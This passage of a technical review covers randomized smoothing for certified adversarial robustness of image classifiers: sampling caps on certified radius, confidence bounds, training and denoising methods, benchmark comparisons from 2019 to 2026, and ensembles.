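The usual procedure loses the most certified radius when the wrong votes are spread over many classes. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.05. The full formula gives a radius of 0.76σ, but the usual procedure abstains. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reports an average certified radius of 0.50 with the usual procedure and 0.61 when the runner-up has its own bound.

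Separate bounds must all hold at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, divide α by the number of classes, which leaves each ImageNet class a failure probability of one in a million. This Bonferroni correction works even when the errors are related. To make the correction less conservative, they use the first batch to sort the classes into a few groups, with the rare classes pooled together, and divide α by the number of groups. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) describes a simpler compromise, which bounds the runner-up separately only if the first batch identifies it with confidence.

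Voráček divides α between two bounds, one for the winner and one for the class with the second most votes. Delattre and colleagues call this kind of split invalid and give a counterexample. The disagreement seems to depend on how the winner is chosen. The true runner-up can't have more votes than the most frequent rival, so a bound computed from that rival's count is safe. If a separate batch chose the winner, the winner's bound is also safe, and splitting α in two is enough. But if the same copies are used to both choose the winner and measure it, the failure probability has to cover every class that could have come first by chance.

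### The cap

The best possible result is that all n copies vote for the candidate. A class with probability p achieves this with a chance of pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α gives the largest lower bound the procedure can return, α^(1/n), and the largest radius is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives this cap for α = 0.001. Its last column shows the radius when 99% of the copies agree. With unlimited copies, that radius would approach 2.33σ.

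| Noisy copies | Largest lower bound | Largest radius | Radius when 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.31σ |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies therefore adds little for an image with 99% agreement, but 0.61σ for one with complete agreement.

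Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 noisy copies that all get the same label, 5σ takes about 24 million, and 6σ about 7 billion. Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for 4σ, about half the exact figure. At the speed of their ImageNet experiment, certifying 5σ would take more than seven hours per image, and 6σ about three months.

No other formula for the bound can remove the cap. Suppose a fixed rule returned a lower bound b above α^(1/n) after n unanimous votes. A class with a true probability between α^(1/n) and b would win all n votes with probability above α, and each time the rule would overstate the class's probability. The rule would therefore exceed its allowed failure rate of α.

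Bounding the runner-up separately doesn't help here either. A rival with no votes in n copies could still have a small probability, and its upper bound is no lower than the one the usual procedure assigns. Dividing α among the bounds also lowers the cap at 100,000 copies from 3.81σ to 3.79σ with two bounds and to 3.64σ with a thousand.

The number of copies also limits the margin under attack. Against an attack of size 2σ, a two-class classifier with unanimous votes has a certified margin of at most 0.36 with 1,000 copies, 0.77 with 10,000 and 0.93 with 100,000. A single model that classified almost every copy correctly could therefore reach a large margin at 2σ with an ordinary number of copies.

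### Abrupt zeros in published tables

Certified accuracy usually declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops to zero at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, report an example on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs in 50 classes. They certified 500 test images with 10,000 noisy copies each and 99.9% confidence. These are the results at σ = 0.25 for a single network trained on noisy images:

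| Radius | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 84.0% | 77.6% | 71.4% | 58.6% | 40.0% | 0.0% |

Certified accuracy also falls to zero between 0.80 and 1.00 for every other method tested at this noise level, including the paper's own method with logical rules. The cap is 3.20σ, or 0.7996, so no method could have certified an image at 1.00. None could have certified one at exactly 0.80 either, so that column appears to depend on rounding. If a single copy had received a different label, the radius would have dropped to 0.78. The 40.0% is therefore probably the share of images for which all 10,000 copies received the correct label.

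The zero at a radius of 1.00 is not evidence that an attack of that size would succeed, because that radius is above the cap. Even with 100,000 noisy copies, the cap would be only 0.95. A nonzero result at 1.00, which is 4σ, would take about 218,000 copies. Adding more noise also raises the cap. At σ = 0.5 it doubles to 1.60, and the zeros in the same experiment start at 1.80.

### Certifying several sensors together

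Yang and colleagues' pipeline certifies each sensor separately and passes the bounds to the reasoning component, so the final guarantee depends on every bound being valid. If each of ten bounds has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 1%. Giving each of k sensors a failure probability of α/k, with α = 0.1%, keeps the overall confidence at 99.9% or higher.

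This lowers the cap only slightly, because the number of copies needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of k. With 100,000 copies, the cap falls from 3.81σ for one sensor to 3.74σ for ten and 3.68σ for a hundred. With 10,000 copies, the corresponding caps are 3.20σ, 3.11σ and 3.05σ. If the reasoning component needs both a lower and an upper bound for each sensor, there are 2k bounds and the cap falls a little further.

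The extra computation matters more. The sensors can share the same noisy copies, since dividing α doesn't require independent errors, but each sensor still has to process every copy. A hundred separate networks processing 100,000 copies each would need 10 million runs per image.

A sensor that averages scores instead of counting votes can have a much lower cap on its radius. The Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so scores between 0 and 1 need a different bound. A common choice is Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the average. Even if all 100,000 copies score 1, the lower bound is 0.994 and the radius is 2.5σ. The empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the observed spread of the scores, raises the cap back to about 3.6σ.

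### Reaching a given radius with fewer copies

Voráček changes the estimate in two ways, the first of which addresses the cap. When the true probability is above α^(1/n), the Clopper-Pearson bound can never exceed the true probability, so the 0.1% failure allowance goes unused. Voráček uses this allowance by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n), or 1 if W is below α. Voráček proves that no valid interval is tighter.

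This removes the fixed cap, but the radius barely grows for most images. For images whose 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the median radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. About one in 40 of these images gets more than 4σ, and one in 1,000 gets an infinite radius. Which images these are depends only on the draw of W, and repeating the draw until W is small voids the guarantee.

Voráček's second change reduces the number of noisy copies needed when the goal is only to check whether an image reaches a chosen radius. The usual procedure fixes that number in advance, even if the first few hundred copies would be enough. The change uses a confidence sequence, which gives a bound that remains valid after every copy, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

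One version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the top-class probability, an imaginary gambler bets on the next vote at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1,000, so the procedure can reject the value with 99.9% confidence when that happens.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image reached a radius of 0.5, and 2,130 for a radius of 2. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries several fixed numbers of copies in turn, needed 1,976 and 4,623. The reduction was smaller in a repeat with a retrained network. Across both runs, the earlier method used between 1.2 and 3.7 times as many copies as the betting version. The betting version doesn't lower the number of unanimous votes that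 a large radius requires, so a radius of 4σ still takes at least 218,000 votes.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, instead accept a smaller radius to use fewer copies. They estimate that n copies preserve about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the average radius, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000.

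One experiment used LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images. The model received harmful requests with noisy copies of an image, and a second language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the text. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and half of the radius with 10,000. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000.

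The estimate assumes that nearly all top-class probabilities are at least 0.7, and it uses a normal approximation that fails when they are very close to 1. An image with a top-class probability of 0.999999 has a true radius of 4.75σ. By the estimate, 1,000 copies would certify 83% of this radius, but the cap allows only 52%.

### Predicting the votes instead of counting them

Three papers from 2026 replace most or all of the noisy runs with a prediction of their outcome. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once on the clean image. They treat its feature layers as linear near that image to approximate the distribution of the class scores under noise. They then convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and draw samples from it. The share of samples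 in which the predicted class has the highest probability replaces the share of votes. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, the method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

Each draw takes almost no compute, so the method can raise the nominal cap by taking more draws. But the Clopper-Pearson bound then covers only the error from drawing finitely many Dirichlet samples, not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28. If the network makes errors far from the clean image, its slope at that image may not reveal them. Lin and colleagues present the guarantee as formal, but a radius beyond the ordinary cap would depend on this approximation.

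Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (*RRISE*, 2026) train a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities from the clean image. They compare its predictions with real vote counts on a separate set of images to choose a single offset δ, which they subtract from every later prediction. One run on the clean image then replaces up to 10,000 noisy runs, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing with a fixed number of copies. Preparing the second network takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images.

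The guarantee holds on average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. Ordinary smoothing limits the failure probability for each image separately, but here the failures could be concentrated in one difficult class. The offset also caps the radius, because the corrected probability can't exceed 1 − δ. An offset of 0.01 would limit the radius to 2.33σ, and an offset of 0.05 would limit it to 1.64σ.

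Zargarbashi and colleagues decide only whether to approve an image at one chosen size of attack, rather than certifying a radius. Their proxy certificate is a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's highest score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average over future images, the test approves at most a chosen share whose labels an attack has changed.

In their ImageNet experiment at radius 0.14 and σ = 0.5, that share was 5%. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, using 2,000 runs per image. The proxy approved 56.11% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. When ordinary smoothing rechecked the images that the proxy had rejected, the total rose to 72.35%, with an average of 829 runs per image. The total can exceed that of smoothing alone because the proxy may approve images that smoothing can't certify.

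This saves runs at small radii, but larger radii require many more calibration images. In the version with one noisy copy per calibration image, the threshold can be set only if 1/(m + 1) is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), where m is the number of calibration images and r is the radius. A radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5 needs fewer than 40 images, while a radius of 2σ needs about 7,500 and a radius of 3σ needs nearly 600,000.

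## Benchmark measurements: how single classifiers score

A trained network's certified radius depends on how well it recognizes noisy images of the true class. The proofs don't determine how well a given network does this, so researchers measure it on labelled test images.

### The trade-off between noise and accuracy

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and ran certification on 500 test images. Their best certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Guessing would score 0.1%. Ordinary accuracy, the share of unattacked images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, fell from 67% to 44% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1.00.

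No single network reached all four figures, because the best noise level depends on the radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, list the ImageNet results of this training method separately for each noise level:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
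| 0.50 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 26.0% | 19.4% | 12.2% |

The zeros come from the sampling cap, which limits the certified radius to 0.95 at the lowest noise level and 1.90 at the middle one. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 0.50, which must be a mistake, since that noise level can't certify a radius of 2 with 100,000 noisy copies. The figure belongs to σ = 1.00, so its network has an ordinary accuracy of 44%, not 57%.

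In the column for radius 0.5, fewer images are certified at σ = 1.00 than at σ = 0.25, even though the true class needs a smaller share of the votes. At σ = 0.25 this radius is 2σ, so the true class needs about 98% of the votes. At σ = 1.00 it is only half a σ, and 69% is enough. But noise at this level destroys much of the evidence for the true class. Its standard deviation equals the whole range from black to white, and on 56% of the photographs the true class doesn't get a certified majority at all.

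Part of that 56% is due to the certificate, because the usual procedure abstains when no class has a majority of the votes. Delattre and colleagues note that bounding the runner-up class separately helps most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more classes.

In the same table, a single classifier has a positive margin under an attack of size 2σ on 49.4% of images at σ = 0.25, 37.2% at σ = 0.50 and 19.4% at σ = 1.00. Among the images with a certified correct label at radius 0, the shares are 74%, 65% and 44%. Whether certifying the true class at 2σ is "challenging" for a single model therefore depends heavily on the noise level.

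### Training for a larger share of the votes

Most later training methods keep the certificate and try to raise the true class's share of the votes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adapted adversarial training to smoothing. For each training image, the method looks for a nearby image that lowers the true class's average score over up to eight noisy copies, then trains the network on noisy copies of that nearby image.

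Cohen and colleagues earlier tried an attack that raises the average loss of the copies instead, and found it ineffective. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's score, so one copy with a score near zero can dominate the average, even though it takes only one vote from the true class. An attack on the average score avoids this problem.

On CIFAR-10, the new training raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabeled images to the training set, raised these figures to 63% and 40%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier directly, gave noticeably smaller certificates.

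Jeong and Shin's consistency training, from 2020, needs no attack. It adds two penalties to ordinary training on noisy images:

λ · E[KL(f̂(x) ‖ f(x + δ))] + η · H(f̂(x)).

Here f(x + δ) is the network's list of class scores for one noisy copy, and f̂(x) is the average of these lists over the noise. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the scores for single copies move away from the average. H, the entropy, is large when the average is spread over many classes. The weights λ and η set the strength of each penalty.

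The penalty is therefore low when the network's votes agree, even on a wrong class. Only the ordinary classification loss favors the correct class. On CIFAR-10, this method reached 58.1% at radius 0.5, about the same as adversarial training without extra images.

### Removing the noise before classification

A different approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and leaves the proof unchanged. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues took the denoiser from a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate pictures by removing noise from them. Their method needs no training specific to smoothing, and at its release it had the best certified accuracy for radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

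If ε is the noise pattern before scaling, the noisy copy is x + σε. The method selects the stage of the diffusion process that matches σ and rescales the copy to suit it. The model then estimates the noise pattern as ε̂, and subtracting σε̂ leaves

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier receives the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimate. The method removes the noise in one step because running the diffusion process step by step would take longer and let errors accumulate.

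Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured the error that remains after denoising on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. As σ grew, the denoised images differed more from the originals in ℓ2 distance and in a measure of visual difference. At high noise levels, a classifier trained on clean photographs therefore receives images unlike its training data. They search for the noise patterns that most confuse the classifier after denoising, then train it on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

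*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines a diffusion denoiser with classifiers already robustly trained for smoothing, then adds a second, local round of smoothing to average out differences between the denoised images. The paper reports that certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 rose from 36.0% to 53.0%.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) got only 28.2% when they reran this method with a different base classifier, which they had fine-tuned on images with Gaussian noise. The 25-point gap is larger than most differences between competing methods, so the choice of base classifier may matter more than the choice of denoiser.

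Lei and colleagues also train a single network that both denoises and classifies. In the first stage, they train it on pairs of noisy images made from the same photograph and noise pattern at slightly different noise levels. The network learns to give both images in a pair similar internal representations, and to give images from other photographs different ones. Because each noise level is linked to the next, heavily noisy images get representations close to those of clean ones. In the second stage, they fine-tune the network separately for each σ, using class labels and consistency penalties.

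The largest of these networks reached 51.2% on ImageNet at radius 1 and 32.6% at radius 2. Accuracy was still rising with network size and training batch size. Skipping the separate denoiser also saves time. With 10,000 noisy copies, the standard version certified an image in 6 seconds, while Carlini and colleagues' method took almost four minutes on the same hardware.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

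The noise level σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image. A system can't simply pick the best σ for each image it receives, because an attacker who alters the image could also change which σ is picked. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this problem. Xia and colleagues' method of the same name, which divides the image into two halves, is unrelated.

They prove that the ordinary radius remains valid within any ball where the chosen σ stays constant. To certify such a ball, they also smooth the chooser, a second classifier whose classes are noise levels such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which gives it its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each certificate gets half of the allowed failure probability, so the overall confidence stays at 99.9%.

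The chooser's training targets come from each training image's certified radius R, estimated at every noise level using 100 noisy copies. Each level gets a target weight proportional to exp(R). For an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, the best level gets 71% of the weight. For one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the best level gets only 36%, because choosing another level would reduce the radius by only 0.1.

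At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that also varies the noise. Certification took about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing. The gain over a fixed noise level is less clear. On ImageNet, a network with σ = 0.5 for every image did better at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and one with σ = 1.0 did better at radius 2. Varying the noise does let one system cover the whole range of radii, while the fixed network with σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.

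One likely reason for the shortfall is the noise used in the chooser. Sun, Mao and Vechev set it at least as high as the largest σ the chooser can select, so that the chooser doesn't automatically limit the final radius. The chooser must therefore classify every image from very noisy copies, and when its votes are divided, it reduces the certified radius below what the main classifier could have given.

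### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. A dash marks a missing figure. Except in the last row, each figure is for the best noise level at that radius, so one row usually combines results from several networks.

| Method | Year | Figures from | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.75 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
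| Training on noisy images | 2019 | Lei and colleagues | 43 | 32 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Adversarial training | 2019 | Salman and colleagues for CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues for ImageNet | 58 | 48 | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 2019 | Salman and colleagues | 63 | 52 | – | – | – | – |
| Consistency training | 2020 | Lei and colleagues | 58.1 | 48.5 | 50 | 44 | 34 | 24 |
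| Diffusion denoiser | 2022 | Lei and colleagues | 55.0 | 47.6 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| Diffusion denoiser, other classifiers | 2022 | Sun, Mao and Vechev | 57.0 | 38.2 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Denoiser with local smoothing | 2023 | *DiffSmooth* | – | – | – | – | 53.0 | – |
| Denoiser with local smoothing, rerun | 2023 | Lei and colleagues | 59.2 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 21.6 |
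| Contrastive denoising | 2025 | Lei and colleagues | 61.4 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Noise level chosen per image | 2025 | Sun, Mao and Vechev | 45.3 | 34.2 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy rose from 43% in 2019 to about 52% at radius 1, and from 27% to about 33% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, the highest figures in the table are from 2019, when Salman and colleagues added unlabelled images, but other methods have since done better. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that their denoiser beat every earlier defence at radius 0.5, although the reruns in the table score lower. At radius 0.75, Lei and colleagues list 52.4% for a 2021 ensemble of ten classifiers. Their comparison understates the 2019 results because it lists adversarial training at 54% and 41%, below the 58% and 48% that Salman and colleagues report even without extra images.

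The contrastive network's lead over diffusion denoisers also depends on the classifier paired with the denoiser. Lei and colleagues used one with as many parameters as their own standard network and measured 41.4% at radius 1. Sun, Mao and Vechev used a classifier with 305 million parameters and measured 52.4%, slightly more than the best contrastive network. At radius 2, the contrastive network scores well above both.

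*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts randomness inside the network's layers and reports 56.7% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 41.1% on ImageNet at radius 1. These figures are hard to use because the certificate assumes that the whole network can at most double the distance between two inputs. The paper proves this for one block of layers and extends it to any stack of blocks, but two blocks that each double a distance can together quadruple it.

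The radii for their ImageNet baseline also look misaligned. For ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5, they list 45.9% at radius 0.25 and 36.8% at radius 0.5, almost exactly what other papers report at radii 0.5 and 1. Even if their results are correct as listed, they would not be the best in any column of the table.

### How easy images dominate the average

Many papers summarise their results with one number, the average certified radius, which counts a mislabelled image as zero. Sun and colleagues show that a useless classifier can score higher on this average than a useful one. Suppose a test set has two classes of equal size and σ is 1. One classifier always returns the same class, and another gives the true class 90% of the votes on every image. With 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier scores 0.565 and the useful one 0.544. With 100 copies, the useful classifier scores higher,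 0.756 to 0.750, but with 200 the constant classifier scores higher again. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores 1.90 and the useful one about 1.27.

This happens because the radius rises steeply near full agreement. Raising the true class's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the average radius as raising it from zero to 76%. An image where that share is below 50% adds nothing, so small improvements on hard images often don't count.

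Training methods have come to reflect this incentive. The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images whose true class has at least a given probability at σ = 1.00, calculated from the certified accuracies that Sun and colleagues report. The middle column of results is for the method in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, which had the highest average radius of the earlier methods they tested at this noise level.

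| True-class probability at least | Certified radius | Plain noise training | Confidence-aware training | Training on easy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 51.5% | 43.2% | 42.0% |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 36.5% | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| 0.84 | 1.0 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 31.1% |
| 0.93 | 1.5 | 13.1% | 24.9% | 25.6% |
| 0.977 | 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| 0.994 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 14.2% | 16.1% |

Compared with plain noise training, confidence-aware training more than triples the share of images that withstand an attack of size 2σ, but it loses the correct label on about one image in twelve. It raises the average radius from 0.534 to 0.815.

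The last column shows how far Sun and colleagues could raise the average radius by favoring easy images. After some ordinary training, they discard the hard images and show the network the easiest ones more often. They also search for noise patterns of the same length that still fool the network. This produced the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested, including 0.844 at σ = 1.00. Among ten earlier papers that changed the model and claimed the best results, they found seven that based the claim on the average radius alone.

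The gains at large radii matter to anyone who needs a wide margin, but a higher average certified radius doesn't mean that more images get the right label. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, together with the full distribution of top-class probabilities.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Some classes also lose more accuracy than others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and measured the smoothed classifiers' ordinary accuracy on each class. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of cat images and 92% of automobile images. At σ = 1.00, it correctly classified 22% of cat images and 68% of ship images. At σ = 2.00, accuracy averaged over several training runs was 5.4% for the worst class and 53.2% for the best.

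Smoothing can erase a class whose images occupy an enclosed region. Suppose the base classifier returns "cat" only inside a ball of radius r. Noisy copies of an image at the ball's centre lie about σ√d away from it, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00. Once this distance exceeds r, most of the copies fall outside the ball and the smoothed classifier never returns "cat". A flat boundary stays where it is, so classes with open regions tend to gain the space that enclosed classes lose.

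The effect is extreme when the network is trained only on clean images. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such a network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on the best one, because nearly all noisy images received the same label. Training on noisy images can enlarge the regions that smoothing would shrink, but it doesn't always restore the balance between classes. It lowers the average loss over single noisy copies, which differs from the loss of the combined vote.

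The average over classes is therefore a poor guide for a system in which each sensor detects a single class. At the same noise level, one sensor may perform as a classifier does on ships and another as it does on cats.

### How much of the gap comes from the data

Some images may be impossible to certify because the data are ambiguous. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of images and labels. It is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class, for example when a blurred animal might be a cat or a dog.

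In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) extend this idea to robustness. A robust classifier has to give the same label to an image and every point within the attack's reach, so they spread each image's label over that neighbourhood. Where neighbourhoods of different classes overlap, no classifier can label both correctly. They prove that this spreading never lowers the Bayes error, and use the resulting error to derive an upper bound on certified accuracy.

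The bound works well when the data distribution is known. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, no classifier can exceed 91.46% ordinary accuracy. For changes of up to 0.15 per coordinate, the bound on certified accuracy is 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate an upper bound of 67.49% when each coordinate changes by at most 2 brightness levels. The best result they cite from 2023 is 62.84%, so if both figures are right, little room for improvement remains in that setting. The bound does not limit the scores in the table, which are for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 or 1.

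The two measures can still be compared, because changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 levels has an ℓ2 length of 0.43, and an ℓ2 certificate of that size covers the change. Salman and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 81% at radius 0.25 and 63% at radius 0.5. Their accuracy at 0.43 must lie between these values, so their networks may already have exceeded the supposed limit.

That would be possible because the CIFAR-10 bound depends on an estimate of the images' true distribution, which is unknown. Zhang and Sun approximate the distribution by placing a smooth bump around each sample and adding the bumps. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, so even a large dataset leaves almost all of the space empty, and the width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes overlap. The 67.49% figure could therefore be too low even if the theorem is correct.

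Some researchers object that the classes in real datasets are well separated, so the Bayes error hardly matters. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information and that human annotators disagreed on more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But label disagreement can explain only part of their bound, which implies an unavoidable error of about 32.5%. They put the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at around 5% or less, and most of the difference comes from the estimated overlap between neighbourhoods.

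*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines a weaker requirement, that the label hold for most allowed changes to the input rather than all of them. This raises the limit on accuracy, because the weaker requirement corresponds to full robustness over a much smaller neighbourhood. The higher limit doesn't apply to randomized smoothing, whose certificates cover every change within the radius.

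### What the scores can establish

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on how often a smoothed classifier would be right under the worst attack of a given size. Lei and colleagues measured it on 500 images, so a score near 50% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The ImageNet scores of 64.4% and 64.0% at radius 0.5 are therefore indistinguishable.

A low score can also have several causes. The best contrastive network certifies 32.6% of ImageNet images at radius 2. On the rest, it may predict the wrong label, give the true class too few votes, or be robust enough but have a certificate too weak to prove it.

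The rise from 37% to about 52% at radius 1 on ImageNet came from better training, denoisers and larger networks, while the radius formula stayed the same. The 2019 scores were not a limit for single classifiers, and the measurements don't show that the current scores are one either. A firm limit would have to come from a property of the images themselves, such as the distance between images of different classes, and it would apply equally to systems with several models or rules.

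## Comparisons with ensembles: more models, no added knowledge

A pipeline of sensors and rules contains several networks, so it might beat a single classifier just because extra networks average out some errors. An ensemble has the extra networks but no rules. Its members learn the same task from the same labels, and it usually predicts the class with the highest average score.

The radius formula holds for any base classifier, including one that averages several networks' scores on each noisy copy. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the proof for weighted averages. The sampling cap and the other limits on single classifiers also apply to ensembles, so an ensemble can enlarge the radius only by returning the winning class on more of the noisy copies.

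### Why averaging raises the top-class probability

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) studies the gap between a network's score for the winning class and its score for a rival. On a given image, this gap varies across noisy copies and across training runs, even when the runs differ only in their random seed. Near a decision boundary, the average gap is small compared with this variation, so the rival often scores higher.

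Averaging the scores of k networks leaves the expected gap unchanged but lowers its variance. If ζ is the correlation between two networks, then

variance for the ensemble / variance for one network = (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k = ζ + (1 − ζ)/k.

The formula applies separately to the variance from the noise and the variance from training, each with its own ζ. The ratio is 1/k for uncorrelated networks and 1 for identical ones. As k grows, the ratio approaches ζ, because averaging can't remove variation that all the networks share. Whatever the value of ζ, three networks remove two thirds of the variance that averaging can remove, and ten remove 90%.

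For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap follows a bell curve over the noise. The radius is then σ times the average gap divided by its standard deviation. If the average and standard deviation are equal for one network, it returns the winning class on 84% of the noisy copies and its radius is σ. With ζ = 0.5, averaging has the following effect.

| Networks | Variance left | Top-class probability | Radius |
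|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 1.00σ |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.890 | 1.22σ |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.902 | 1.29σ |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.911 | 1.35σ |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.919 | 1.40σ |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.921 | 1.41σ |

Ensembling does not in itself favour the true class. If the average gap on an image favours a wrong class by half a standard deviation, the true class gets 31% of the votes from one network and only 24% from an unlimited ensemble. Once the networks are trained, only the noise varies from vote to vote, so averaging over training runs protects against an unlucky run but doesn't make the votes on different noisy copies more consistent.

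Horváth and colleagues checked their model on 50 small networks, using 100 images with 1,000 noisy copies each. It fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and less closely at σ = 1.00, where the assumption that scores respond linearly to noise starts to fail. For one randomly chosen image, the fitted model predicts that increasing the ensemble from one network to 50 raises the expected certified radius by 191%. Testing 50 times as many noisy copies with one network raises it by only 28%.

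### Measured gains and their cost

The table gives Horváth and colleagues' certified accuracy in per cent, first for one network and then for the ensemble. The CIFAR-10 ensembles have ten networks and use σ = 0.5, which can't certify a radius of 2. The ImageNet ensembles have three networks and use σ = 1.00.

| Dataset and training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
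| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 42.2 → 49.8 | 22.0 → 29.8 | 10.8 → 15.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 48.8 → 49.4 | 36.0 → 38.6 | 22.4 → 26.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 46.0 → 45.8 | 37.2 → 38.8 | 28.0 → 30.4 | – |
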